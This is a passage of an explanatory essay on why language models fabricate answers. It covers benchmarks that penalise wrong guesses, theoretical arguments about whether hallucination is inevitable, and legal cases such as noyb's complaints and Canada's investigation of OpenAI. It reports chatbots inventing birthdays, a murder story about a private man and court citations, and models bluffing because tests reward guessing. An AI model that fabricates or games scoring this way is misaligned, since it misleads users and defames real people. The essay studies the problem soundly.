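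Wei Xing, of the University of Sheffield, raised two practical objections in *The Conversation*, where academics write for the public. Users who expect a confident answer to everything may abandon a chatbot that keeps answering "I don't know". Estimating confidence properly also takes extra computing, which adds to the cost of every question.

Refusals coincided with lost engagement in the student messages that Ammari and colleagues analysed, which gives the worry about users some support. But how often a cautious chatbot declines depends on what people ask. A good model can answer most everyday questions, so it would need to decline mainly obscure ones. A test with several stated thresholds also doesn't force a company to pick the strictest. The company can set a low threshold for a general chatbot and a high one for a product sold to hospitals.

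The remedies differ in how much computation they need. The consistency check in the *Nature* experiment at least doubles it, because the model answers every question twice and then compares the answers. Stating the penalty only adds a sentence to the instructions, and a model that has learned in training to abstain needs no second answer. Kalai and colleagues say that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate.

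The Algorithmic Bridge also doubts that companies will cooperate, since the new scoring would make their products look worse in a competitive market. One reader of the review called the paper "a giant cope" that blames the evaluations for faults in the technology. The suspicion is understandable because three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. Still, the paper hardly excuses the company, which could have trained its models differently whatever the leaderboards rewarded.

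### Who penalises wrong answers now

The preprint's influence is clearest in AA-Omniscience, a test launched in November 2025 by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) cite the preprint in *AA-Omniscience* when they explain why their test penalises wrong guesses. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point and an abstention leaves the score unchanged. The total runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero.

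Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the new test among the nine that make up the company's Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking of models by overall score. This partly achieves what Kalai and colleagues asked for, since bluffing now counts against a model in the index, but they proposed changing the existing tests rather than adding a new one. FrontierCode 2.0, another of the nine, grades a model's code on whether a project's maintainers would accept it, which gives the model no obvious credit for admitting that it has no solution.

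Other tests use weaker or different penalties. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, part of a public collection of tests, reports the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. It also combines overall accuracy with accuracy on the questions the model attempted, using their harmonic mean. This works out as

*F* = 2*c*/(1 + *c* + *w*)

where *c* is the share of right answers and *w* the share of wrong ones. Wrong answers lower the score, but not by much. A model gains by guessing whenever its chance of being right is more than half of its current *F*. With an *F* of 0.3, for example, it should answer anything it is more than 15% sure of. That would rule out a blind guess at a birthday but allow a great many bad answers. Even so, the formula would put gpt-5-thinking-mini (0.30) ahead of o4-mini (0.24), reversing their order on accuracy.

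Artificial Analysis runs a version of a legal test from the company Harvey. In the current version, a document that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. This is a severe penalty for fabrication, but a model that submits nothing presumably gets no credit either.

Developers have started to report such figures too. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it published abstentions and errors on SimpleQA alongside accuracy. According to the notes of Kalai's MIT lecture, Anthropic used a net score with the same rule as AA-Omniscience in 2026. Kalai also pointed out in the lecture that a penalty of 1 still rewards answering whenever a model is more than 50% sure. That may be fine for a trivia question about a birthday, but not in a hospital where staff use the birthday to confirm that a patient is getting the right treatment.

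### Have the models changed?

When AA-Omniscience appeared, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 13. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

The published scores and rates are enough to work out roughly how often each model was right, was wrong or gave no full answer:

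| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Net score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 40% | 6% | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

The figure for Gemini 3 Pro Preview uses the 54% accuracy and 88% hallucination rate given in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. That article defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers, which can't be right, because correct and wrong answers would then add up to more than 100%. Under Artificial Analysis' definition, the two percentages give almost exactly the reported score of 13.

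Gemini 4 Carbon gets only about 5 percentage points more questions right than Gemini 3 Pro, but its wrong answers have fallen from about 40% to 5%. Nearly all of its improvement comes from declining to answer questions it would have got wrong. Accuracy scoring would capture very little of this improvement and would rank Claude Fable 5.1 well above Gemini 4 Carbon. With a penalty of 3 instead of 1 for each wrong answer, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 about 2.

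The comparison over time isn't exact, because the October version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy. But that change lowered most models' scores, so it can't explain the rise. Developers also don't seem to have simply trained on the published questions. Across 86 models, the average scores on the public and secret questions differed by only 0.2 points.

A low hallucination rate alone is a poor guide, however. In an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, though judging by its name it has only about a billion parameters. A model can get such a rate by declining to answer almost every question. The net score is harder to game this way, since a model that never answers scores zero.

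So at least some models have changed as Kalai and colleagues wanted, but it is unclear whether the new scoring is the reason. Google may have trained Gemini 4 to do well on tests that penalise wrong answers, or it may have responded to customers who were tired of invented answers. When Artificial Analysis launched its test in November 2025, it attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates, while OpenAI and xAI did well mainly through accuracy. Anthropic's models had therefore learned to hold back when unsure before this test could have influenced their training.

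Kalai and colleagues had warned that a single test that penalises errors would have little effect against many that reward guessing, and GPT-5.5's results fit that warning. OpenAI released the model seven months after its own researchers had published the preprint. Artificial Analysis found that it had the highest accuracy of any model at the time, but it gave a wrong answer to about six of every seven questions it failed to get right. It still came first on the Intelligence Index, even though AA-Omniscience, then one of the ten tests in the index, penalised it for each of those errors.

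## Is fabrication built into language models?

New scoring rules can reduce fabrication only if models are capable of fabricating less. Some critics think they aren't, because fabrication is inherent in the technology. They give at least four reasons: models are indifferent to truth, a model that never errs is mathematically impossible, small errors compound over a long answer, and current models are designed with no way to withhold an answer. Writers often combine these reasons. Mohsin and colleagues, for example, combine limits on computation, limited memory and tests that reward guessing into a single argument that hallucination is an "intrinsic property" of language models. But each reason needs its own evidence, and a remedy that addresses one may not address another.

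### Indifference to truth

In 2021, the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" because, they argued, the models string words together by probability without reference to meaning. In 2024, Hicks and colleagues called ChatGPT's output "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for what people say when, unlike liars, they don't care whether it is true. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) make a similar point about training in *Incentives or Ontology?*, writing that truth "plays no role in next-token prediction".

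The claim that language models have no concern for truth is nearly right about pretraining, since the training text has no labels for true and false. But a model can be accurate without that concern, because the truth affects what people write. Thousands of pages give Einstein's birthday as 14 March because he was born on 14 March, so a model that predicts those pages well will usually get the date right.

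Indifference therefore explains little about how often a model will err, or why it errs more on obscure people than on famous ones. It does explain why a false answer reads just like a true one, because the same process produces both. This is a good reason to check answers whatever their tone.

The claim is weaker for finished assistants. Wei and colleagues rewarded Llama for right answers and penalised wrong ones, so truth did play a role in its training. A critic can reply that the model still cares only about the reward, if it cares about anything, but that objection concerns the model's nature rather than how often it makes errors.

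### A theorem about every possible model

The best-known mathematical argument comes from Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They define a hallucination as any output that differs from the one correct output. They prove that every model fails to reproduce at least one possible set of correct answers.

The proof uses a diagonal argument, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Imagine a numbered list of models and a numbered list of questions. With three of each, and only yes-or-no answers, the start of the table might look like this:

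| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **no** |
| Invented truth | no | yes | yes |

Model 1 answers "yes" to Question 1, so the proof sets the true answer to "no". It then reverses Model 2's answer to Question 2, Model 3's answer to Question 3, and so on down the diagonal. The true answers in the bottom row therefore differ from each model's answers at least once. More training doesn't help, because the list already includes each model at every stage of its training. If the questions allow more than two answers, a similar construction makes every model wrong infinitely often, by setting the true answer to each new question to one that none of the models listed so far has given.

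The proof defines the correct answers to contradict the models' answers, so it does not show that a model must get any particular fact wrong. For example, the birthdays of everyone alive form a finite list, which a very simple program could store.

The theorem also gives no error rate. Infinitely many errors can still be rare. For example, there are infinitely many possible questions more than a million words long, but people hardly ever ask one. The theorem therefore does not by itself show that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", as Mohsin and colleagues conclude from a version of it. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that enough good training data can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as we like, even if infinitely many questions still produce one. They conclude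 that the data or the algorithms are to blame when hallucinations cause practical problems.

Their result is not very reassuring either. They assume nothing about how questions relate to answers, so a model can't work out one answer from another and may need an impossibly large amount of data. A hospital or law firm can't use either theorem to predict how often a particular chatbot will be wrong.

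Xu and colleagues identify some real tasks that are too hard for current models. One is to list every string of a given length that uses only two letters. For strings of 50 letters, the list has more than a quadrillion entries, so a model that claims to have completed it is making that up. But a model could reply that the list is too long, and Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues similarly count "I don't know" as a valid answer when a model is asked to decrypt a message that no computer could decrypt in practice.

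They also exempt models that consult outside knowledge, such as a database, because those models learn about the truth from more than their training examples. This exemption works only if the outside source has the right answer. A model with a fixed database is still a computer program, so someone could repeat the diagonal construction against the two together. In practice, a database helps because it contains the facts people ask about.

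### Do small errors multiply?

Yann LeCun (2024), then chief AI scientist at Meta, offered a more practical argument in slides for a talk at Harvard. A language model writes one piece of text at a time, and each piece has some probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. The probability that an answer of *n* pieces is correct is then

*P*(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If a model writes an answer piece by piece, and each piece has an independent 1% chance of making the answer wrong, an answer of 10 pieces is correct about 90% of the time and one of 100 pieces about 37% of the time. An answer of 1,000 pieces has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being correct. LeCun concluded that such models "cannot be made factual" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

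Accumulating errors can't be the main reason a model invents a birthday, because an answer such as "15-06" is only a few tokens long. They matter more in long reports, programs and proofs.

The argument assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. A mathematical treatment, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), still assumes that later text never undoes an earlier error.

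Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that most pieces of text carry very little risk. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of pieces depended strongly on distant context. Nearby words almost determine the rest, such as the end of a common phrase. If nine pieces in a 100-piece answer each have a 1% risk and the others have none, the whole answer is correct 91% of the time, compared with LeCun's 37% when all 100 have that risk. But if each of the nine has a 10% risk, the figure drops to 39%. The argument therefore depends on how risky the important pieces are, and on whether their number keeps growing as the text gets longer. Arbuzov and colleagues expect it to grow slowly or even stop growing, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all these quantities on one test.

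Errors that aren't independent can also make things worse, because a model reads its own mistakes as it continues. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for this:

*qₜ* ≈ *q*(1 + *c*)ᵗ⁻¹

where *q* is the risk of failure at the first step, *c* is the effect of earlier errors and *qₜ* is the risk at step *t*. With *q* at 1% and *c* at 0.05, the risk at the fiftieth step is about 11%. These numbers are only an illustration, and the paper doesn't fit the formula to data. But the effect itself is plausible, since Fan and colleagues found that models sometimes repeated wrong references later in a conversation.

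Writing one piece at a time may not be what causes fabrication. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) sets out a standard defence of the method, that a model that predicts the next piece can in principle represent any probability distribution over whole texts. Kalai and colleagues add that people also produce one word at a time. The defence shows what an ideal model could do, but real models make errors, so it matters whether they can recover from them.

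Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra but asks whether it describes systems that work with a checker. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one wrong 1% of the time. An unchecked draft has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being right. If a checker rejects every faulty step and the model retries it, the model will need about 1,010 attempts on average to complete all 1,000 steps.

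AI systems have now produced long proofs that pass such checks. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been an open problem since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

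These proofs show that long AI-written texts don't have to contain an error. They are weaker evidence about a model that writes a single draft without help, because a system using Lean can find and fix its mistakes, and a finished proof doesn't show how many drafts failed. Most chatbot answers are also harder to check than a proof. If a model gives the wrong university in a biography, no program like Lean will catch the error before the model invents a professor there.

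### The argument from architecture

Ackermann and Emanuilov attribute fabrication to the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. In an earlier paper, *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025), they call transformers "coherence engines". A transformer learns how words relate to other words but has no contact with the things the words refer to. It must also keep producing text, so when it has too little information, they argue, it fills the gap with something coherent.

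Their example is a request to explain how Galileo's lessons about the motion of the planets and stars influenced Aristotle, who died almost 1,900 years before Galileo was born. They expect a model to write a fluent account of this influence, even though it can often give both men's dates when asked directly. They concede that the best current models are less likely to make this mistake, but say that later training and retrieval only mask the flaw. Users still benefit from getting fewer false answers, but the theory is hard to test because they can dismiss any improvement as more masking.

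*Incentives or Ontology?* (December 2025) replies directly to Kalai and colleagues. Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that rewards can't teach a model when to abstain, because it has no internal state that corresponds to not knowing. They say "I don't know" is just another string of words that a transformer has learned to produce in certain contexts.

That last point is true but only slightly weakens the case for better incentives. To the reader, a model that writes "I don't know" has declined to answer. The model needs to do this at the right times, and in experiments on Claude, Anthropic found internal signals that help it do so, though imperfectly. Training also matters a great deal, since Wei and colleagues greatly changed how often Llama gave wrong answers without altering its architecture. Incentives can clearly help, even if they haven't eliminated fabrication.

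### The Licensing Oracle

Ackermann and Emanuilov base their claim that only an outside checker can eliminate hallucinations on their own experiment, described in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025). Most of the questions were about American rivers. The checker, or "oracle", used a database of 118,047 short statements, such as that the Colorado River flows through Colorado.

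The system retrieves the relevant part of the database and gives it to a language model, which writes an answer. Software then breaks the answer into short statements of the same form. The oracle looks up each one in the database and applies a few rules, for example that a river's source must be higher than its mouth. If any statement fails, the user gets "I don't know" instead of the answer.

| System | Right answers |
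|---|---:|
| Gemma 3 4B, a small model | 16.7% |
| The same model after training on the facts | 8.5% |
| The same model after training to abstain | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with ordinary retrieval | 89.5% |
| Retrieval from the database, with the oracle | 89.1% |

The oracle let through no false answers, according to Ackermann and Emanuilov. Its share of right answers was no higher than with ordinary retrieval. The remaining 11% of questions presumably ended in "I don't know", whereas the system with ordinary retrieval had no way to abstain. Ackermann and Emanuilov report almost the same results on 595 questions about which philosophers influenced one another.

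The perfect record largely follows from how the paper defined success. It counted an abstention as appropriate if the database didn't support the answer, which is also when the oracle abstains. It also treated the database as correct, although a language model had filled in about 15% of the rivers' attributes. If that model invented a river's length, the oracle would accept the false value.

In calculating their scores, they also assume that the software splits every answer into statements correctly. The oracle rejected only half of the statements that broke its rules. It can't determine which river an ambiguous question refers to, so it might approve a fact about the Colorado River in Texas when the user meant the one in the Grand Canyon. They ran each test only once, and some of their numbers are inconsistent. The dataset contains 17,726 questions, but the result for ordinary retrieval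 covers 23,781.

The experiment is also a poor test of incentives, because it didn't change any reward or scoring rule. The closest it came to testing them was training a version of Gemma by imitation to say "I don't know". Only 57% of that version's abstentions were appropriate, which is a bad result, but it comes from one small model and one method. The version trained on the facts did worse than random guessing, which would score 20% by the paper's figure, so something may have gone wrong in the training or marking.

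The test shows that where a reliable database covers the subject, a checker can block answers that the database doesn't support. It doesn't show that nothing else would work, and the paper acknowledges that "alternative architectural approaches remain possible".

### What a system that never fabricates gives up

Kalai and colleagues reply to all such claims of inevitability with their imaginary system, which has a fixed list of answers and a calculator and abstains on everything else. It would never fabricate, so fabrication can't be inevitable for every system that answers questions. They argue that fabrication is inevitable only for calibrated base models.

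"Calibrated" here means only that a model matches its training text, as in the proof. An assistant that says "I don't know" much more often than people do in that text can fail this test and still report its confidence accurately. Developers therefore lose little by giving up this kind of calibration after pretraining.

They would lose far more by adopting the imaginary system. It couldn't summarise a report, translate a letter or write a program, and it might not even recognise a listed question if it were reworded. The example refutes the claim that fabrication is unavoidable, but it doesn't show that anyone can build a useful chatbot that never fabricates.

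Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work that describes the trade-off more generally. For many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. Real models fall between these extremes. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, makes few errors on Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall but leaves over a third of the questions without a full answer. Whether that is a good balance depends on what someone uses the model for.

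### Which remedies follow?

LeCun wants a different architecture, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes as predicting abstract representations instead of the next word. His case for it goes beyond fabrication. The Decoder reports his view that language models have superhuman knowledge in text form but lack a basic understanding of physical reality.

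Such an understanding might prevent some errors about how objects behave, but it wouldn't supply Kalai's birthday. Any system that lacks the date has to find it or decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues' analysis of pretraining doesn't depend on transformers or next-word prediction, so training a new design to match the same text would push it toward errors in the same way.

A less drastic response to the compounding argument is to train models to recover from their mistakes. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) proposes an "erasable" form of reinforcement learning, on the grounds that a model can't take back an early one by itself. Such training would help more with long chains of reasoning than with a single missing fact.

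The evidence is strongest for outside checkers, at least where people can state exactly what counts as correct. Formal proof is the clearest case, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the user intended. For ordinary facts, a checker will reject true answers that are missing from its database and accept false ones that are in it. It is therefore a reasonable choice for a company's product catalogue, but a poor one for questions about recent news or little-known people.

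Human reviewers can check subjects that no database covers. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Xu and colleagues' theorem as a reason to rely on retrieval and human intervention, and to try to manage hallucination rather than eliminate it. The advice is sensible, but measured error rates support it better than the theorem does. Reviewers also need a way to check each claim, because a fabricated answer may not look suspicious.

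Xu and colleagues also recommend "fences", lists of critical tasks that nobody should fully automate with language models. They conclude that models without outside aids or human control shouldn't make safety-critical decisions automatically. That may well be right for current models, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. Suzuki and colleagues point out that infinitely many mathematical functions can't be computed by any computer, yet computers have been very useful. To decide where to put a fence, people need to know how often a model gets that particular task wrong and how much harm an error would do, and they can't work out either from the theorem.

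## Which explanations entered law and policy?

Courts and regulators have had to deal with fabrications while researchers were still arguing about the cause. Many legal and regulatory demands still assume one. For example, an order to correct a record makes sense only if the model keeps a record. Other demands don't depend on the cause, since a lawyer can check whether a case exists without knowing why a chatbot invented it.

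### A birthday and a murder

In April 2024 the Vienna-based privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority about another wrong birthday. The complainant was a public figure, reported by Fortune (2024) to be noyb's founder, the lawyer Max Schrems. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date instead of telling users it didn't have the information.

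The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people the right to have false data about them corrected. Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but that would also block all other information about him. noyb asked the authority to investigate, to make OpenAI disclose what data it held on Schrems, and to impose a fine.

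noyb quoted OpenAI's own explanation, that ChatGPT predicts the words most likely to come next. But it also complained that OpenAI couldn't say what data ChatGPT "stores about individual people". Shoufan and Esmaeil's students held the same two pictures, of a word predictor and of a search engine with a store of facts. A right to correction fits the store of facts much better. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, and it is hard to see which entry anyone would correct.

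noyb's next complaint against OpenAI concerned a far more damaging answer. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The crimes were invented, but ChatGPT had his home town and the number and sex of his children right.

noyb's *Complaint* (2025), filed with the Norwegian authority, explains that language models calculate how probable a combination of words is and display the most likely result. It asks the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and "fine-tune" the model so that it gives accurate results about Holmen. It also asks for a temporary limit on OpenAI's use of his data and suggests a fine.

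The explanation is roughly right, but the remedies don't follow from it. A model that assembles a story from probabilities may hold no copy of the story to delete, although one did remain in the saved conversation, as noyb pointed out. Fine-tuning could change the answers about Holmen, but the model might be just as likely to invent a crime for somebody else. To answer accurately about Holmen, it would also have to learn more about him, even though he is a private person and the complaint was about privacy. Training the model to reply that it doesn't know who Holmen is would avoid both problems, but noyb didn't ask for that.

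A similar case shows why looking for false data may not reveal the cause of an error. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* recalls a journalist who had long reported on trials and whom ChatGPT falsely described as a criminal, mixing him up with the cases he had covered. His articles may have been entirely accurate. If so, the error came from an association between his name and a crime, much like the association that leads a model to pick Einstein when the question rules him out.

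By the time noyb filed the Holmen complaint, OpenAI had released a model that searches the web. heise online reports that ChatGPT no longer generates the murder story, which noyb attributes to web search. According to The Decoder, OpenAI was still reviewing the case and looking for ways to reduce hallucinations.

Both complaints ended up in Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base. The first reached a complaint-handling unit there in January 2025, and the case log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed it as pending late that year. noyb had tried to keep the Holmen case in Norway by naming OpenAI's American company and arguing that the Dublin office mostly did sales. noyb recorded that the Irish authority had nevertheless taken the lead by June 2025, and the complaint was still pending when noyb published its *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

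### Does a model contain personal data?

The Irish authority did settle a different complaint, from someone in the Netherlands who wanted a copy of all the personal data OpenAI had used to train its models. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI answered that its training text isn't linked to particular identities and has no index like a search engine's. The company could look for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but it didn't find this person's. It promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training. The complainant didn't reply when the authority asked whether that was enough, so the authority treated the dispute as resolved.

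That case was about the training text. Whether the finished model contains personal data too is a question on which German authorities have disagreed.

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection, argues that language models do not store personal data. A model breaks a name such as Mia Müller into the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and keeps only numbers that describe how such fragments tend to occur together. In Hamburg's view, these numbers reflect patterns in language, not information about anyone called Mia Müller. On this view, people can demand correction of a chatbot's output but not of the model, and a company could lawfully use a model that somebody else trained unlawfully.

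The argument that fragments of text hold no personal information is weak, because the letters on a birth certificate also mean nothing separately. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented people, the models could recall birth dates they could not have inferred from patterns in language. This shows that information about individuals can survive training, however the law classifies it.

Hamburg's better argument is that extracting training text from a model usually takes disproportionate effort. Under European case law, data counts as personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate trouble. Hamburg thought that extraction usually takes a targeted attack by experts, who then need the original text to tell a real extract from a hallucination.

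The data protection authority of Baden-Württemberg took a different position in October 2024. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, the authority holds that the numbers in an AI system may identify a person, so the provider has to assess whether outsiders could extract personal data from it.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, addressed the question in its Opinion 28/2024. Pesch (2025), in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, cites the opinion to argue that a model should be treated as personal data when someone is reasonably likely to identify people from it. Pesch, a law professor, thinks publicly available general models clearly meet this test, since a user can extract training data just by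 asking "Who is…?" Pesch also reports, relying on two sources, that Hamburg gave up its view at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training.

The dispute over whether models store personal data matters less for fabrications than the attention it gets suggests. A made-up birthday may never have appeared in the training text, so proof that the model stores real birthdays wouldn't help anyone correct the false one. Pesch complains that the legal debate dwells on extraction and neglects hallucinations, which can produce false claims even about people the training text never mentioned. Hamburg accepts that the GDPR covers a chatbot's output, so someone in Holmen's position can rely on it without proving that the model stores personal data.

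### Italy fines, Canada negotiates

Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. Chiara (2025) lists the GDPR's accuracy rule among the many provisions that the authority found OpenAI had broken. On 18 March 2026, a court in Rome annulled the fine, which had been the only final GDPR enforcement action in Europe on generative AI (Cross-Border Data Forum, *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, 2026). The judgment rested almost entirely on a procedural point, according to PPC Land (2026), so it is little evidence of whether a chatbot can comply with the accuracy rule.

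Canadian regulators have examined the causes in more detail. The federal privacy commissioner and the authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta jointly investigated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and published their findings on 6 May 2026. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) begins its explanation with word prediction, noting that the most likely next word may not be the most accurate one.

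In the full findings, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners added other causes. OpenAI had trained the models partly on social media and discussion forums, where people post rumours and opinions about one another. The regulators also noted that many experts consider hallucination inherent in language models. They accepted that permanently correcting an error may be "almost impossible", because ChatGPT's answers don't come from a database of facts.

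The regulators didn't accept this as an excuse. Canada's federal law requires personal information to be as accurate as its purpose demands. Errors that would be serious in a housing application can be acceptable in a wedding speech. But users can't judge whether ChatGPT is accurate enough for their purpose unless somebody has measured its accuracy, and OpenAI admitted that it had never tested how accurate GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about people. The regulators quoted an OpenAI co-founder who recalled that "the model likes to fabricate things" and that the company released ChatGPT after limited tests in which it seemed somewhat more factual than other models.

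OpenAI described several ways of dealing with false statements about a person, some of them introduced during the investigation:

| Measure | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | OpenAI tries to fine-tune the model to correct a confirmed error | It may fail, and it does little for people who haven't complained |
| Blocklist | Filters stop ChatGPT from answering questions about the person | True information disappears too |
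| Blocking one detail | A filter withholds a particular detail about a public figure | Someone has to notice the error first |
| Prompted web search | ChatGPT looks for current information when a user asks about the person | The web may contain nothing about the person, or something false |
| Masking | Software hides names, phone numbers and similar details before training | True facts disappear along with false ones |

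The ability to block one detail is close to what Schrems wanted in 2024, when OpenAI said it could only block everything. So at least part of OpenAI's answer described the product at the time, not a permanent limit of the technology.

Masking fits the theory that models copy false statements from their training text, but it fits less well with the evidence on missing facts. If the training text no longer contains anything about a private person, a model that answers anyway has to make something up. Masking helps privacy, but it could increase fabrication unless the model also learns to decline such questions. OpenAI told the regulators that it had trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to refuse requests for private information, but the regulators still found false statements about private individuals.

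There is better evidence for web search, at least for people with some online presence. The regulators welcomed it because it lets users check the sources, but noted that ChatGPT doesn't always search.

OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings but promised further changes and quarterly progress reports, and the federal commissioner declared the complaint "conditionally resolved". The British Columbia and Alberta regulators did not declare it resolved, because OpenAI cannot get the consent that their laws require for text it collected from the web. Quebec's regulator made no finding on accuracy. Quebec law requires accuracy only when a company uses the information to make a decision about someone, and the regulator saw no evidence that this had happened with ChatGPT.

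### Who has to check?

Courts have mostly treated invented citations as something a lawyer should expect and catch. The first widely publicised case was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, in which a New York lawyer relied on decisions ChatGPT had made up. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) recalls hoping that the story would "inoculate" other lawyers against the same mistake, and calls that hope naive.

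Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a worldwide database of such cases. It held 206 in July 2025, according to NPR (2025). By April 2026 Charlotin had counted 1,352. Vaquill, a legal software company, reported on its blog that the total was 2,184 on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

The case counts show that warnings haven't stopped the problem, but they don't measure how often models fabricate. They depend on how many people use chatbots to write court papers and how many judges and opponents look up the citations. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin told NPR that there were probably many more cases.

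AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice. The judge wrote, "Ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse." Another judge, Linda Kevins of New York, objected that invented cases waste the time and money of the court and the other side. They may also damage the reputation of judges falsely named as authors of the opinions.

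These reasons apply whatever caused the error. Lawyers had to check their citations long before chatbots existed, and a made-up case is unusually easy to detect because it won't be in the law reports. A real case that doesn't support the lawyer's point is harder to spot. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2026 change to one American state's court rules that covers both problems by requiring filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Lawyers still need to check citations when they use specialist research tools, which Magesh and colleagues found also hallucinate.

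OpenAI also tells its users to check the answers. ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance* reports that a European Data Protection Board task force on ChatGPT thought such warnings useful for preventing misunderstandings, but not enough to satisfy the GDPR's accuracy rule. Speaking to TechCrunch, a noyb lawyer objected to the idea that a company can spread false information and then add "a small disclaimer".

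The Canadian regulators looked at the disclaimer itself, a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. It appeared in small grey type below the input box, not beside the answer. In one test, ChatGPT wrongly linked an academic to a research project and reaffirmed the claim when asked to confirm it. GPT-3.5 never gave its sources, so even a user who took the warning seriously had no practical way to act on it.

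It is reasonable to require lawyers to check a chatbot's output and still not let OpenAI rely on its users to do so. A lawyer chooses to use the chatbot, has access to law reports and answers to the court, but Holmen can't make strangers verify what they read about him.

A company that puts a chatbot on its own website can plead ignorance less credibly than a lawyer or OpenAI can. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after flying. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. The missing-facts explanation is no defence here, because the airline had written the rule that its chatbot got wrong. The paper dates the error to before ChatGPT became popular, so the chatbot may not have been a language model.

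### Accuracy in law and accuracy in tests

Li and colleagues reviewed European and American rules and found that regulators mostly treat hallucination as a failure of accuracy. Britain's data protection authority has asked how its accuracy rule applies to the output of generative AI. A report for the European Data Protection Board suggests measuring accuracy to reduce factual errors. For AI agents, it suggests measuring accuracy at each step of a task as well as at the end.

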